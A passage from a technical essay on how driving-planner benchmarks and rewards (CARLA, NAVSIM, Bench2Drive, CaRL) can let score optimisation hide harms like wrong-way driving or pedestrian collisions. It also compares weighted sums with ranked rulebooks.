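Whether stopping early raises a planner's score depends on the length of the test routes. On 10.3 km routes, it does for any planner that loses more than about 9% of its penalty factor per kilometre. Bench2Drive uses the same kind of score on routes of about 150 metres, where a planner would have to lose more than 99.8% per kilometre to gain from stopping early. TransFuser++ scored 84.21 on Bench2Drive without doing so.

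CARLA changed the formula in March 2025 and gave this as the reason. Participants, its announcement explains, were no longer trying to complete the route but to find "the best possible moment to stop". Under the version 2.1 formula, if the coefficients would add up to $c$ over a full route and infractions again come at a steady rate, the score is

$$S(x) = \frac{x}{1 + cx}, \qquad S'(x) = \frac{1}{(1+cx)^2} > 0,$$

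so driving further always raises it. CARLA calls the new penalty linear, but only the sum in its denominator is linear. The score itself flattens out and can never exceed $1/c$. Zimmerlin and colleagues had proposed a score that really is linear in distance, $100\,x\,I$, which multiplies completion by the penalty per kilometre instead of the penalty so far.

The old formula rewarded TransFuser++ for stopping early, whereas the new one rewards a bad planner for carrying on despite further collisions. Suppose that all of TransFuser++'s infractions were collisions with vehicles. A factor of 0.43 per kilometre would then mean about 17 collisions over the full route, which makes $c$ about 11.9 under the new coefficients. Stopping at 11.5% of the route would score 4.9, while carrying on to the end would score 7.8, with about 15 more collisions.

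The new formula can still reward stopping early if the planner can predict an infraction. A car that has driven 90% of a route cleanly, and would run one stop sign in the last 10%, scores 90 if it stops and 80 if it finishes. The result that driving further always raises the score assumes a steady rate of infractions.

The problem in this case is how much progress it takes to offset a given number of infractions in the score. If that amount is set badly, a planner can exploit it even though the score leaves out no attribute, unlike the one in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem.

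### Three blind spots in NAVSIM's score

Omissions from the score do matter in NAVSIM. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) compared several published planners before and after optimisation for PDMS or a similar score. In most pairs, the same network learned first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning, so the comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of optimisation than a leaderboard does.

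They split scoring into four steps. A simulated controller executes the path $u$ that the planner requests ($T$), software measures the resulting motion ($m$), a mapping turns the measurements into subscores ($h$), and a formula combines them ($G$):

$$S(u) = G(h(m(T(u)))).$$

A difference in driving can disappear at any of these steps. Zhu and colleagues group these losses into three blind spots: the formula omits the difference, a threshold hides it, or the controller smooths it out before it is measured. Their scores run from 0 to 1, so 0.01 is one point on the usual 100-point scale.

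#### Omission

PDMS gives no weight to driving direction. To test what this allows, Zhu and colleagues built 42 pairs of paths in 37 of NAVSIM's hard scenes. In each pair, one path followed the centre of the route, and the other had the same speed but ran 1.75 or 3.5 metres to one side, in an oncoming lane. Both paths passed the collision and drivable-area gates, covered almost the same distance, and had identical subscores for time to collision and comfort. On the second path, the car travelled an average of 8.80 metres in the wrong direction, but the average difference in PDMS between the two paths was 0.000019.

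When Zhu and colleagues recalculated the scores with direction as a gate, the wrong-way paths scored 0.797 lower on average. With direction as a term of weight 2 in the weighted average, they scored 0.157 lower. The simulator had detected the wrong-way driving, but averaging it with the other terms reduced its effect on the score.

These paths were artificial, and a planner trained on PDMS might not exploit the gap. The next table shows results for trained planners. Direction compliance is 1 if the car travels less than 2 metres against traffic within any one second, 0.5 if it travels between 2 and 6 metres, and 0 beyond that. Jitter measures how much the heading of the planned path wobbles, in radians.

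| Planner | PDMS | Direction compliance | Lane keeping | Jitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 0.863 → 0.905 | 0.980 → 0.967 | 0.860 → 0.802 | 0.50 → 1.69 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | 0.869 → 0.903 | 0.980 → 0.974 | 0.857 → 0.832 | 0.64 → 1.56 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.879 → 0.905 | 0.987 → 0.985 | 0.863 → 0.851 | 0.48 → 0.55 |
| NoRD | 0.738 → 0.846 | 0.946 → 0.963 | 0.813 → 0.827 | 0.99 → 0.78 |

Both sizes of ReCogDrive gained about 0.04 in PDMS and got worse at all three things that PDMS does not measure. The drop in direction compliance was small, about one scene in a hundred, but statistically significant, unlike Qwen-Drive's.

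NoRD is the counterexample, because it improved on PDMS, direction, lane keeping and jitter together. It started from a much lower score, so it had more room to improve without getting worse on other measures, like a planner in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model that has not yet reached its resource limit. It also chooses from a fixed set of paths taken from human driving, which may prevent odd solutions. Zhu and colleagues mention both possibilities but tested neither.

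Part of NoRD's gain came from its progress subscore, which rose by 0.091 although its planned paths became slightly slower and shorter. PDMS counts progress as zero in any scene where the car fails a gate, and NoRD now passed the gates in 92.3% of scenes instead of 81.7%. In the scenes it passed, progress barely changed. The planner had mostly learned to stay on the road, but a reader who saw only the subscores would conclude that it had learned to get further.

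Searching for a high score while the car is planning can have the same effect as training. TOAD does this by searching for a path with a higher predicted PDMS, without changing the network. In the hard scenes, the path with the highest prediction gained 0.008 in PDMS after one round of search, but direction compliance fell from 0.94 to 0.91. The path that TOAD finally uses did better on direction because TOAD also penalises discomfort and straying from its original proposals. When a later version of TOAD included direction in the search target, compliance rose slightly. This is consistent with the earlier fall being caused by leaving direction out of the target, although the two versions also differed in their networks and other weights.

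#### Thresholds

PDMS scores comfort only as pass or fail, so a gentle ride gets the same comfort score as one just below the limits. Of 291,504 combinations of planner and scene, 410 (0.14%) failed the comfort test. One of the test's six checks can never fail, because the simulated car's sideways acceleration is always zero.

DiffusionDriveV2 generates 800 candidate paths per scene, and in 274 of 450 hard scenes several of them tied for the highest driving score (PDMS). An average of 147 paths shared first place. Some tied paths required about six times as much sideways acceleration as others, so choosing by score alone would not favour the gentler ones.

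Zhu and colleagues found a similar gap in nuPlan's closed-loop score. After reinforcement learning, a planner called Plan-R1 scored 0.034 higher in tests where other traffic replayed its recorded movements, but its peak forward jerk rose from 0.77 to 0.90 m/s³. Its comfort subscore stayed at nearly 1. This increase in jerk is hardly dangerous, and the planner's paths became steadier in other ways, so the result is clearer evidence of an insensitive subscore than of harm.

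A ranking can stay the same under a finer measure. Zhu and colleagues replaced the pass-or-fail comfort test with three continuous versions, and DiffusionDriveV2 stayed ahead of its predecessor under all of them. It kept between 65% and 98% of its lead, depending on the version and the scenes.

#### Execution

In NAVSIM, a simulated controller steers the car along the planned path as closely as realistic vehicle motion allows, and the score applies to the path the car actually drives. After reinforcement learning, ReCogDrive-2B's peak planned acceleration rose from 1.14 to 2.84 m/s², but the car's peak forward acceleration rose only from 0.88 to 1.20 m/s² because the controller removed most of the increase.

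Zhu and colleagues also edited the plans directly. Smoothing DiffusionDriveV2's paths removed 70–74% of their jitter and changed the average PDMS by less than 0.01. For Qwen-Drive, they evened out the speeds along each path, which nearly halved the largest planned change of speed and changed PDMS by 0.0002. Because the edited plans pass through both the controller and the thresholds, these tests can't show which of the two hides more of the changes.

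The broader EPDMS detects some of this. Under its official two-stage test, the reinforcement-trained versions of ReCogDrive and Qwen-Drive had scores indistinguishable from those of their imitation-trained versions, with changes of −0.008, −0.008 and +0.003, while NoRD kept a gain of 0.079. The reinforcement-trained ReCogDrive and Qwen-Drive planners stayed on the road more often, but their subscore for consistency between successive plans fell steeply, from 0.81 to 0.34 for Qwen-Drive on the original scenes.

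### Gains that depend on how the car follows its plan

A controller is meant to smooth out rough plans, and a jerky plan does no harm if the car moves smoothly, but the planner then depends on the controller. Zhu and colleagues tested how strongly it depends on the controller in WorldEngine, a simulator that renders new camera images as the car moves. The car drove for four seconds in each of 288 scenes and replanned every half second, while other road users repeated their recorded movements. The scenes were harder than average because they came from cases in which another planner had failed.

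They executed plans in two ways. In one, NAVSIM's controller followed the plan. In the other, called playback, the simulator moved the car exactly to the position the plan gave for half a second later. Everything else was the same, including the first plan in every scene.

| Planner | PDMS with the controller | Change | PDMS with playback | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 0.580 → 0.798 | +0.218 | 0.688 → 0.452 | −0.236 |
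| ReCogDrive-8B | 0.628 → 0.786 | +0.158 | 0.690 → 0.490 | −0.200 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.697 → 0.834 | +0.136 | 0.787 → 0.398 | −0.388 |
| NoRD | 0.462 → 0.648 | +0.186 | 0.516 → 0.672 | +0.156 |
| TOAD | 0.843 → 0.916 | +0.073 | 0.761 → 0.854 | +0.093 |

After reinforcement learning, Qwen-Drive's score rose by 0.136 with the controller but fell by 0.388 under playback. The number of scenes in which it left the road fell from 66 to 27 with the controller and rose from 26 to 111 under playback. Both sizes of ReCogDrive also improved with the controller and got worse under playback, while NoRD and TOAD improved under both methods.

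Qwen-Drive's failures seem to come from repeated replanning. In an earlier set of playback runs, 82.6% of the plans from the reinforcement-trained version included a slowdown shortly after the next replanning step, but at that step the new plan usually raised the speed. All seven revisions raised the planned speed in 196 of 287 scenes, compared with one scene for the imitation-trained version. In one of the 196 scenes, every plan included a slowdown shortly ahead, but the car approached a junction at 4.9 m/s, sped up to 17.1 m/s within four seconds and left the road.

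The controller limited this effect, cutting the average upward revision from 2.17 to 0.58 m/s, presumably because the car never reached the planned speeds and the planner therefore received a lower speed from it. When Zhu and colleagues held the first plan fixed, the choice of execution method made almost no difference to the trained version of Qwen-Drive.

Playback is the less realistic method, because a real car has mass and a controller, so the playback column is not a forecast of what these planners would do on a road. With the controller, all five planners improved, most of them by more than they had on NAVSIM, which is good evidence that optimising the score can improve closed-loop driving. The reversal shows that the gain depends on both the planner and the controller, so a developer who replaces the controller has to test again. Zhu and colleagues note that they have not shown that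 training exploited the controller's smoothing.

### Do NAVSIM scores predict closed-loop results?

Blind spots of this kind might not matter much in practice if planners with a higher PDMS also drove better in an independent closed-loop test. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected published results for eight planners that had both a PDMS from NAVSIM and a driving score from Bench2Drive. The rank correlation was 0.90, where 1 would mean that both benchmarks ranked the planners in the same order. This is strong for such a small sample, and much better than the correlation for displacement error in a separate set of seven planners, which was −0.36 and not statistically distinguishable from zero.

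Individually, the subscores correlated less strongly with the driving score: 0.83 for progress, 0.71 for drivable area, 0.59 for time to collision and only 0.45 for at-fault collisions. With eight planners, a correlation of 0.45 could easily be chance. The collision subscores also covered a narrow range, from 97.8 to 99.5, and leaving out one planner, SafeDrive, raises their correlation to about 0.67.

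SafeDrive had the best subscores for collisions, drivable area and time to collision, and came third on PDMS but fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues blame overcautious driving, which CARLA penalises as driving too slowly, but that explanation doesn't fit their own data well. SafeDrive's progress subscore, 84.3, was higher than those of two planners that beat it on Bench2Drive (82.3 and 81.8). The Bench2Drive figures they used also come from a version of the test that reports slow driving separately from the driving score. Differences in how the eight teams built and trained their systems, or the variation of about 5 points between runs of the same planner, could be just as important.

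In the same study, the product of the drivable-area and progress subscores, which leaves out collisions, predicted the Bench2Drive ranking exactly as well as the full PDMS did. The agreement between the two benchmarks is therefore no evidence that PDMS tracks collisions. A planner could rank high on both because it stays on the road and gets far, while its rate of hitting people could be anywhere within the narrow range that current planners cover.

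Wang and colleagues also compared different planners, rather than the same planner before and after optimisation. A score can rank a group of planners well and still be a poor measure of how well one of them drives after being trained to maximise it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their correlations don't show that raising a subscore causes better driving.

### Collisions before and after optimisation

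None of the studies cited here reports separate counts of pedestrian collisions before and after a planner is optimised for a score. Zhu and colleagues come closest in their appendices, which count at-fault collisions of all kinds together. In their earlier playback runs, ReCogDrive-2B had at-fault collisions in 15 of 286 scenes before reinforcement learning and 63 after it, while its open-loop PDMS on the same scenes rose by 0.094. For Qwen-Drive, the count rose from 11 to 72 and the open-loop PDMS rose by 0.050. But the closed-loop score fell in these runs too, so anyone who computed it would have seen a problem.

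In two of their other comparisons, the total and the collision subscore come from the same drives, which makes them closer to the case of a total hiding a particular harm. Plan-R1's closed-loop score on nuPlan rose from 0.855 to 0.889, while its collision subscore went from 0.956 to 0.953, a change Zhu and colleagues could not distinguish from zero. The improvement came entirely from other things, mainly staying on the road. ReCogDrive-8B, with the controller in WorldEngine, rose from 0.628 to 0.786 while its collision subscore fell from 0.95 to 0.93, a small drop with no estimate of uncertainty. These results support the claim that a total can rise a good deal while collisions stay about the same, but they are weak evidence that collisions get worse.

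Zimmerlin and colleagues counted pedestrian collisions separately, but to test a change in training data. The rule-based driver that TransFuser++ imitates used to brake for pedestrians still hidden behind parked vehicles. After an adjustment, it braked later and more sharply, stopping about four metres in front of a pedestrian in plain view. Planners trained on the new recordings hit about a quarter as many pedestrians, probably because the camera image now showed the reason for braking. The rule-based driver's own rate of hitting pedestrians did not change. Pedestrian collisions can therefore be counted separately in CARLA, and the count can change substantially for reasons unrelated to the score.

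For now, the pedestrian case rests on the arithmetic of the scores and on these analogous harms. The analogy with driving direction is imperfect because PDMS ignores direction, so the reward does nothing to discourage a decline there. Hitting a pedestrian sets the scene's score to zero, so training does discourage it, and how strongly depends on how many training scenes put a pedestrian in the way. A closer analogy may be the difference between hitting a pedestrian and hitting a car, which PDMS also ignores.

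## Can better weights fix the problem?

Raising the weight on pedestrian collisions increases the penalty for each collision, but enough progress or comfort elsewhere can still offset it. Some sensible compromises between safety and progress also never get the highest score, whatever the weights.

### Weighted sums and the Pareto front

A weighted sum multiplies each measurement $f_i$ by a weight $w_i$ and adds the results:

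$$S = w_1 f_1 + w_2 f_2 + \dots + w_n f_n$$

Only the ratios between the weights matter, since doubling all of them leaves the ranking unchanged. Most of the training rewards that Abouelazm and colleagues reviewed are unweighted sums.

A planner is on the Pareto front if no alternative does better on one objective without doing worse on another. All three planners in this invented example are on it. Each planner's score is the percentage of trips it completes on time, minus a fixed number of points for each pedestrian collision in the test.

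| Planner | Trips on time | Pedestrian collisions | Score at 4.9 points per collision | Score at 5.1 points per collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 90% | 10 | 41.0 | 39.0 |
| Balanced | 65% | 6 | 35.6 | 34.4 |
| Cautious | 50% | 2 | 40.2 | 39.8 |

The balanced planner beats the bold one only if the penalty per collision is more than 6.25 points, and beats the cautious one only if it is less than 3.75. No weight meets both conditions, so the balanced planner never comes first. But a city that required at least 60% of trips on time and no more than seven collisions would have to choose it. On a graph of the two objectives, the balanced planner lies on the worse side of the straight line between the other two, and a point there can never have the best weighted sum.

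The example also shows how sensitive the choice of planner can be to the weights. Raising the penalty for a collision from 4.9 to 5.1 points switches the winner from the bold planner to the cautious one, which has a fifth as many collisions but completes far fewer trips on time. Someone who adjusted the weight in small steps to find a compromise would go from one planner to the other without finding it.

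One objection is that a fleet could beat the balanced planner by using the bold planner for half its trips and the cautious one for the rest, which would average 70% on time with six collisions. This is reasonable if only the averages matter, but the bold planner would still drive half of all trips. The weighted sum wouldn't single out that mixture either. At exactly 5 points per collision, every mixture of the two planners gets the same score, and at any other weight one of the two planners alone scores highest.

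A score doesn't have to be a weighted sum. Subtracting 0.43 points times the square of the number of collisions gives the bold planner 47.0, the balanced one 49.5 and the cautious one 48.3. The balanced planner scores highest, but the formula achieves this by penalizing the first collision very lightly, by 0.43 points, compared with 8.2 for the tenth.

### Ways of setting weights

#### By hand

A designer usually picks the weights, trains a planner and then adjusts the weights. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) uses about the simplest version, which gives 1 point for reaching the goal and subtracts 1 for a collision and 1 for leaving the road. Under these weights, hitting a pedestrian counts the same as hitting a car or driving off the road, and reaching one destination makes up for it.

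A designer can also give pedestrian collisions their own weight, as CARLA does. Under its current coefficients, hitting a pedestrian counts as about 1.4 times as bad as hitting a vehicle. Abouelazm and colleagues found few guidelines for choosing such weights and noted that the best ones may differ between manoeuvres.

#### From injury costs

Governments put a money value on preventing deaths and injuries when they decide which road improvements to pay for. A designer could do the same in a score by estimating the chance of each injury from the speed and the type of road user, then multiplying that chance by the injury's cost. Pedestrians would get more weight than car occupants at the same speed, because they have no vehicle to protect them.

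Under this method, many small time savings can outweigh a death. Suppose, using invented figures, that a death costs 10 million dollars and an hour of a passenger's time is worth 20 dollars. One death then equals 500,000 hours, so saving one minute on each of 30 million trips makes up for killing one pedestrian. The method assumes that time saved for people in the car can compensate for the death of someone outside it.

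The approaches that come closest to a fix in the review by Abouelazm and colleagues scale the collision penalty by the damage, the type of road user or the car's speed. The reviewers say that damage is extremely difficult to calculate outside a simulator and consider speed more practical. LeTS-Drive's penalty, for example, is proportional to $v^2 + 0.5$, where $v$ is the speed, so the penalty for a collision at 10 metres per second is about four times the penalty at 5. But a formula based on speed alone still gives the same penalty for hitting a person as for hitting a wall at the same speed.

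#### From human ratings

Another option is to ask people how good a drive was. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset from the self-driving company Waymo with 4,021 recordings, each 20 seconds long, of situations that make up less than 0.03% of driving. For a critical moment in each recording, trained raters choose three possible five-second paths and score them from 0 to 10.

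Each path starts with 10 points. Raters deduct 2 for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for unnecessary braking or inefficient driving. They can deduct extra points when a path has several faults. These deductions act as weights, and by default one safety fault counts as much as unnecessary braking and inefficient driving combined. A path whose only fault was hitting a pedestrian would keep 8 points, above the 6 that Xu and colleagues treat as the minimum for a safe path. In practice, a rater would probably also deduct points for legality and reaction time, which would leave 4, or use the extra deductions.

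The rater feedback score then compares a planner's path with the three rated ones, 3 and 5 seconds ahead. For a path with rating $s$, the planner gets

$$s \times 0.1^{\max(d-1,\,0)}$$

where $d$ is the larger of the sideways and lengthwise distances between the two paths, each divided by its tolerance. Within the tolerances, the planner gets the full rating. The score takes the best result of the three, averages over the two times and raises anything below 4 to 4.

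The tolerances are wide. For a rated path that starts at 11 metres per second or faster, they are 1 metre sideways and 4 metres lengthwise at 3 seconds, and 1.8 and 7.2 metres at 5 seconds. At lower speeds they shrink to as little as half these values. If the best path brakes hard and stops 3 metres short of a pedestrian, a planner that stops 3.5 metres further would hit the pedestrian and still get the full 10, because the formula measures closeness to the rated path and doesn't check for collisions. The method therefore depends on the assumption that a path close to a good one is also good, which is least reliable when a person is just beyond the stopping point.

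The floor of 4 also limits how much a terrible path can reduce the score. If all 1,505 test recordings count equally, a drop from 10 to 4 on one of them lowers the average by 0.004 points.

Xu and colleagues left out collision checks because they need the position and movement of every object, and some of the recordings contain things like a flock of birds. Leaving the road can also be the right decision in an emergency, which a rater can recognise but a fixed rule can't capture.

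Optimising for the ratings raises the score. The planner Poutine, which used the rater feedback score as its reward in reinforcement learning, reached 7.99. AutoVLA, which used displacement error instead, reached 7.56. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the choice of reward, although the two planners also had different training data. They give no collision counts, so it's unclear whether Poutine is any safer around pedestrians.

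Designers can also infer weights from recorded driving by finding weights that make the human drivers' choices optimal. This assumes the drivers gave pedestrians the right amount of care. The recordings would need to contain enough close encounters with pedestrians to show how much care that was.

#### By training on many weightings

The fourth approach postpones the choice of weights until after training. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained one network at Apple on 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated driving. It controlled every vehicle, cyclist and pedestrian. Each had its own random weights for reaching its goal, avoiding collisions, keeping to its lane, obeying lights and signs, and moving smoothly, which the network received as input. Some drove cautiously, others tended to run red lights, and a few would drive against the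 traffic. After training, a developer can make the planner more or less cautious by changing the input weights, without retraining it.

This could be useful for studying the trade-off, because a developer could test the planner at many collision weights, count the pedestrians it hits at each, and plot the results. But the reward is still a weighted sum, so the plot could still miss compromises like the balanced planner, and somebody still has to choose a setting before the car goes on the road. Benchmarks are a poor guide to that choice. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues note that CARLA penalizes running a red light nearly as heavily as hitting a vehicle, while nuPlan does not penalize it.

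According to *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), a designer who uses random weights must still choose the range from which to draw them. Random weights also can't fix a badly defined term or add a missing one. Sisask, who trained planners in a similar way, found that the planners exploited the reward at traffic lights and had no incentive to stop at stop signs.

The method assumes that pedestrians behave like the simulated ones, which have also learned to avoid collisions. Recorded pedestrians don't react. In nuPlan, the planner had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenes, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues attribute four to recorded pedestrians who walked into the car while it was stopped or swerving. They blame most of the others on faulty starting positions or sensor noise. These explanations seem fair, but they are the developers' own assessment of their planner.

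### CaRL and simpler rewards

Jaeger and colleagues tried to remove most of the weights instead of improving them. They reward their planner, CaRL, only for progress along its route, and infractions reduce that reward or cut it short.

They were reacting to rewards like Roach's, which adds up separate terms for the right speed, position and heading. Roach earned its full speed reward for standing still at a red light. Since lights in CARLA are red most of the time, some copies learned to wait through the green light for the next red one. Many stopped doing this during training but still slowed down as they approached a green light.

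CaRL's reward gives less credit for progress the more the car exceeds the speed limit, and none at 8 km/h over it. It also gives no credit for driving on the pavement or in an oncoming lane. If the car comes within about a second of a collision, the reward halves its credit for progress over the next 500 simulator steps (50 seconds), which discourages near misses as well as collisions.

CaRL's simpler reward was not always better than Roach's. With small batches of experience per training update, Roach's reward produced a CARLA driving score of 34 and CaRL's produced 21. With batches four times as large, Roach's score fell to 2 and CaRL's rose to 38. Larger batches make it practical to train on much more driving, and the final version of CaRL trained on 300 million steps. Jaeger and colleagues compared this version with their own reproductions of three other learned planners and with PDM-Lite,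 a rule-based planner. The collision figures are presumably per kilometre, CARLA's usual unit.

| Planner | Method | Driving score | Pedestrian collisions | Vehicle collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Lite | Hand-written rules | 73 | 0.00 | 0.18 |
| CaRL | Reinforcement learning | 64 | 0.01 | 0.36 |
| PlanT | Imitation learning | 62 | 0.07 | 0.43 |
| Roach | Reinforcement learning | 22 | 0.45 | 2.42 |
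| Think2Drive | Reinforcement learning | 7 | 0.97 | 2.55 |

The planners with higher totals also hit fewer pedestrians, so the total did not hide pedestrian collisions in this comparison. CaRL's reward gave pedestrians no special weight, which suggests that a planner can get much better at avoiding them just by learning to avoid collisions in general.

The table doesn't show how much of this was due to the reward, because CaRL also had far more training and a wider view of the road than Roach. The simulator gave all of these planners the exact positions of other road users, so the test doesn't cover failures to detect a pedestrian. Hitting one pedestrian per 100 kilometres would be an appalling rate on real roads, although these routes stage between 5 and 21 dangerous situations in one or two kilometres.

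CaRL's reward still gives a collision a finite penalty. A full route is worth 100 points, and a car that collides loses 1 point plus whatever it could still have earned. On an otherwise perfect drive, a collision loses 51 points halfway along the route but only 2 points when 99% of it is done. The penalty is the same for hitting a pedestrian as for hitting a traffic cone. A clear advantage over many older rewards is that this one has no penalty for waiting. A car that lets a pedestrian cross can still earn the full 100 points, and loses only through discounting, which makes later points count for less.

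The problem of shrinking collision penalties appeared when Jaeger and colleagues moved CaRL to nuPlan, where scenes last 15 seconds even if the car has already finished its route and has no reward left to gain. The planners drove aggressively and took less care to avoid collisions, so the researchers added a bonus for every moment without a major infraction. The bonus makes up 60 of the 100 available points. Pedestrians remained one of the planner's difficulties, which the researchers attribute to pedestrians' small size and flexible movement.

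Jaeger and colleagues also trained a version with nuPlan's weights for progress, time to collision, speed and comfort, and twice as much experience. With recorded traffic, its total score rose from 91.3 to 93.9, while its collision subscore fell from 97.4 to 97.2. With reactive traffic, the total rose from 90.6 to 93.1 and the collision subscore stayed at 97.1. Matching the weights to the benchmark seems to have improved mainly comfort and progress. They don't recommend this reward in general, because it made planners worse in early CARLA experiments.

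### For and against weights

The best argument for weights is that they can rank any two drives, including two bad ones. If a car can't avoid a collision, weights can make its planner choose to hit a parked car rather than a person. Reinforcement learning needs such comparisons constantly, because nearly every drive is bad early in training.

Weights also make trade-offs explicit. Driving near people always puts them at some risk in return for progress, even if nobody has written down how much risk is acceptable. Once the weights are in a formula, critics can work out what they imply and object, as Knox and colleagues did.

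The main argument against relying on better weights is that enough progress can offset any finite penalty. If a planner earns 1 point per kilometre and loses 1,000 for hitting a pedestrian, its score rises if it drives 1,001 kilometres further for each extra person it hits. Multiplying the penalty by ten only raises the threshold to about 10,000 kilometres. Capping the reward for progress helps within one route, since a route worth 100 points can't offset a penalty of 200, but it doesn't help once the score averages over many routes. Ruling out the trade completely would require giving collision avoidance strict priority over progress, which amounts to an infinite weight.

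Very large weights also make training harder. Suppose a collision deducts a million points and happens once in 100,000 drives. If each update uses 1,000 drives, about 99 updates in 100 contain no collision and give the planner no information about the penalty. In the remaining one, a single collision lowers the average score by 1,000 points and outweighs everything else. Training can then become unstable or need much more driving to average out the swings.

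The other danger, which Knox and colleagues accepted, is that a heavy penalty teaches a planner early in training not to move. Jaeger and colleagues keep CaRL's final deduction small for this reason. They also describe an earlier reward that penalised only collisions and leaving the road. A planner trained with that reward learned to drive only because it also imitated people and because recorded traffic ran into it when it stood still. Neither danger justifies a light penalty in the score used to evaluate the finished planner.

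### Publishing the subscores

A more modest remedy is to keep the weights and publish each subscore beside the total, as CARLA's infraction counts already are. CaRL and PlanT are only 2 points apart on the driving score, but PlanT hit pedestrians about seven times as often. A reader who cares most about pedestrians can see this in the counts without accepting any particular weights.

Pedestrian collision rates should appear with the number of collisions and the distance driven, because these events are rare and a rate may be based on only a few. If CaRL's figure is per kilometre, a rough calculation from the number and length of its test drives gives about four pedestrian collisions in 400 kilometres. Because of rounding alone, the count could be anywhere from two to six.

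Bench2Drive reports success rates for five driving abilities: merging, overtaking, emergency braking, giving way and obeying traffic signs. These rates give more detail than the driving score, but the one for emergency braking combines scenes where pedestrians step out with scenes where cars cut in. A planner could get better with cars and worse with pedestrians without changing that rate. Waymo's dataset would allow a finer breakdown, because it labels pedestrian and cyclist scenes separately.

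Publishing subscores doesn't change which planner ranks first or what a planner learns from its reward. Developers competing for the top of the leaderboard still have the same incentive to raise the total score.

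## Can rules be ranked instead of added up?

Yes, rules can be ranked. If the rule against hitting people ranks first, no gain in progress or comfort can make up for breaking it. Ranking works best for comparing two finished drives. It is harder to use for planning, because every option carries some risk. Averaging the ranking's results over many drives also brings the trade-offs back.

### How a rulebook compares two drives

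A rulebook is a set of rules with an order of priority. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues introduced rulebooks in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019) to specify how nuTonomy's self-driving cars should behave.

Each rule $r$ takes a complete drive, including the movements of everyone else on the road, and returns a number. Zero means no violation, and larger numbers mean worse violations. For a speed limit, the number could be the time spent above it. For collisions with people, Censi and colleagues suggest the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that braking still reduces the violation when the car can no longer avoid a collision. The rules can use different units because the rulebook never adds their numbers together.

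The order of priority is a pre-order. It has to be consistent, so if A ranks at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then A ranks at least as high as C. But it doesn't have to rank every pair. Two rules can be related in three ways, for which Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, gives examples:

- One ranks above the other, such as avoiding collisions above using turn signals correctly.
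- They rank equally, such as staying on the road surface and driving in the lane's direction.
- They are incomparable, such as protecting property and protecting animals, because nobody has decided how they relate.

A drive $x$ is at least as good as a drive $y$ if, for every rule that $x$ violates more than $y$ does, there is a higher-ranked rule that $x$ violates less:

$$x \lesssim y \iff \text{for every } r \text{ with } r(x) > r(y), \text{ some } r' > r \text{ has } r'(x) < r'(y).$$

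If this holds for $x$ against $y$ but not for $y$ against $x$, then $x$ is strictly better.

Suppose a cyclist falls in front of a car. In one drive, the car swerves over the lane line and misses the cyclist, and in the other, it stays in its lane and hits the cyclist.

| Rule, from highest to lowest | Swerves | Keeps its lane |
|---|---|---|
| Do not hit people outside vehicles (energy transferred) | 0 joules | 1,500 joules |
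| Stay in the lane (time outside it) | 3 seconds | 0 seconds |
| Drive smoothly (peak sideways acceleration) | 4 m/s² | 0 m/s² |

1. Swerving is worse on lane keeping and smoothness. The collision rule ranks above both, and swerving does better on it, so swerving is at least as good as keeping the lane.
2. Keeping the lane is worse on the collision rule, and no rule ranks above that one. Keeping the lane is therefore not at least as good as swerving.
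3. Swerving is strictly better.

The result would be the same if the car spent 30 seconds outside its lane, but in a weighted sum, enough seconds would outweigh the cyclist.

When every rule has its own rank, as here, the comparison is lexicographic. It works like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same.

#### Pairs without a verdict

Now suppose both drives miss the cyclist. One crosses the lane line and leaves plenty of room, while the other stays in its lane and passes too close. If clearance and lane keeping are incomparable, neither drive ranks above the other. Censi and colleagues consider this useful because a regulator could fix the few priorities that matter most and leave the rest to manufacturers. A planner still has to choose, so a developer must eventually rank the two rules. In a test with a stationary vehicle, nuTonomy's planner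 crossed the lane boundary to leave more room when clearance ranked higher, and stayed in its lane when lane keeping ranked higher.

Two equally ranked rules also don't determine which of two drives is better if each drive does better on one of them. But a developer may combine equally ranked rules into one, for example with a weighted sum, so weights can still be used within a rank, though not between ranks.

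#### What goes at the top

The result depends heavily on what the top rules measure. Censi and colleagues ran a test in which two vehicles suddenly appeared 12 metres ahead of a car travelling at 9.5 m/s. Both moved slowly towards the car, one in its lane and one in the opposite lane. At its maximum braking of 3.5 m/s², the car needed 12.9 metres to stop, too far to avoid even a stationary vehicle, so it was bound to hit something.

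When a single rule covered all collisions and measured them by the car's speed at impact, the planner swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more room to slow down. When a rule against at-fault collisions ranked above a rule against other collisions, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle that was coming the wrong way. The impact was faster, but it broke only the lower-ranked rule because the car was not at fault.

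If a pedestrian who runs into the road counts as having caused the collision, a rulebook with only those two rules could also make a car hit the pedestrian rather than swerve into a parked car. A rule on human safety above both would prevent this. Censi and colleagues put human safety at the top of their illustrative hierarchy and consider all the other priorities open for discussion. nuTonomy's rulebook had about 15 rules, but Censi and colleagues estimated that full coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including "do not scare farm animals", in about a dozen ranked groups.

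Ranking also makes even a slight violation of a higher rule count for more than a severe violation of a lower one. If the rule against hitting cyclists ranks above the rule against hitting vehicles, a car following the rulebook would choose a high-speed crash with an oncoming car over brushing a cyclist at walking pace, even if the crash kills the people in both cars. A designer can avoid this by measuring harm to everybody in a single top rule, but then has to decide how to add up injuries to different people.

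### Small risks and thresholds

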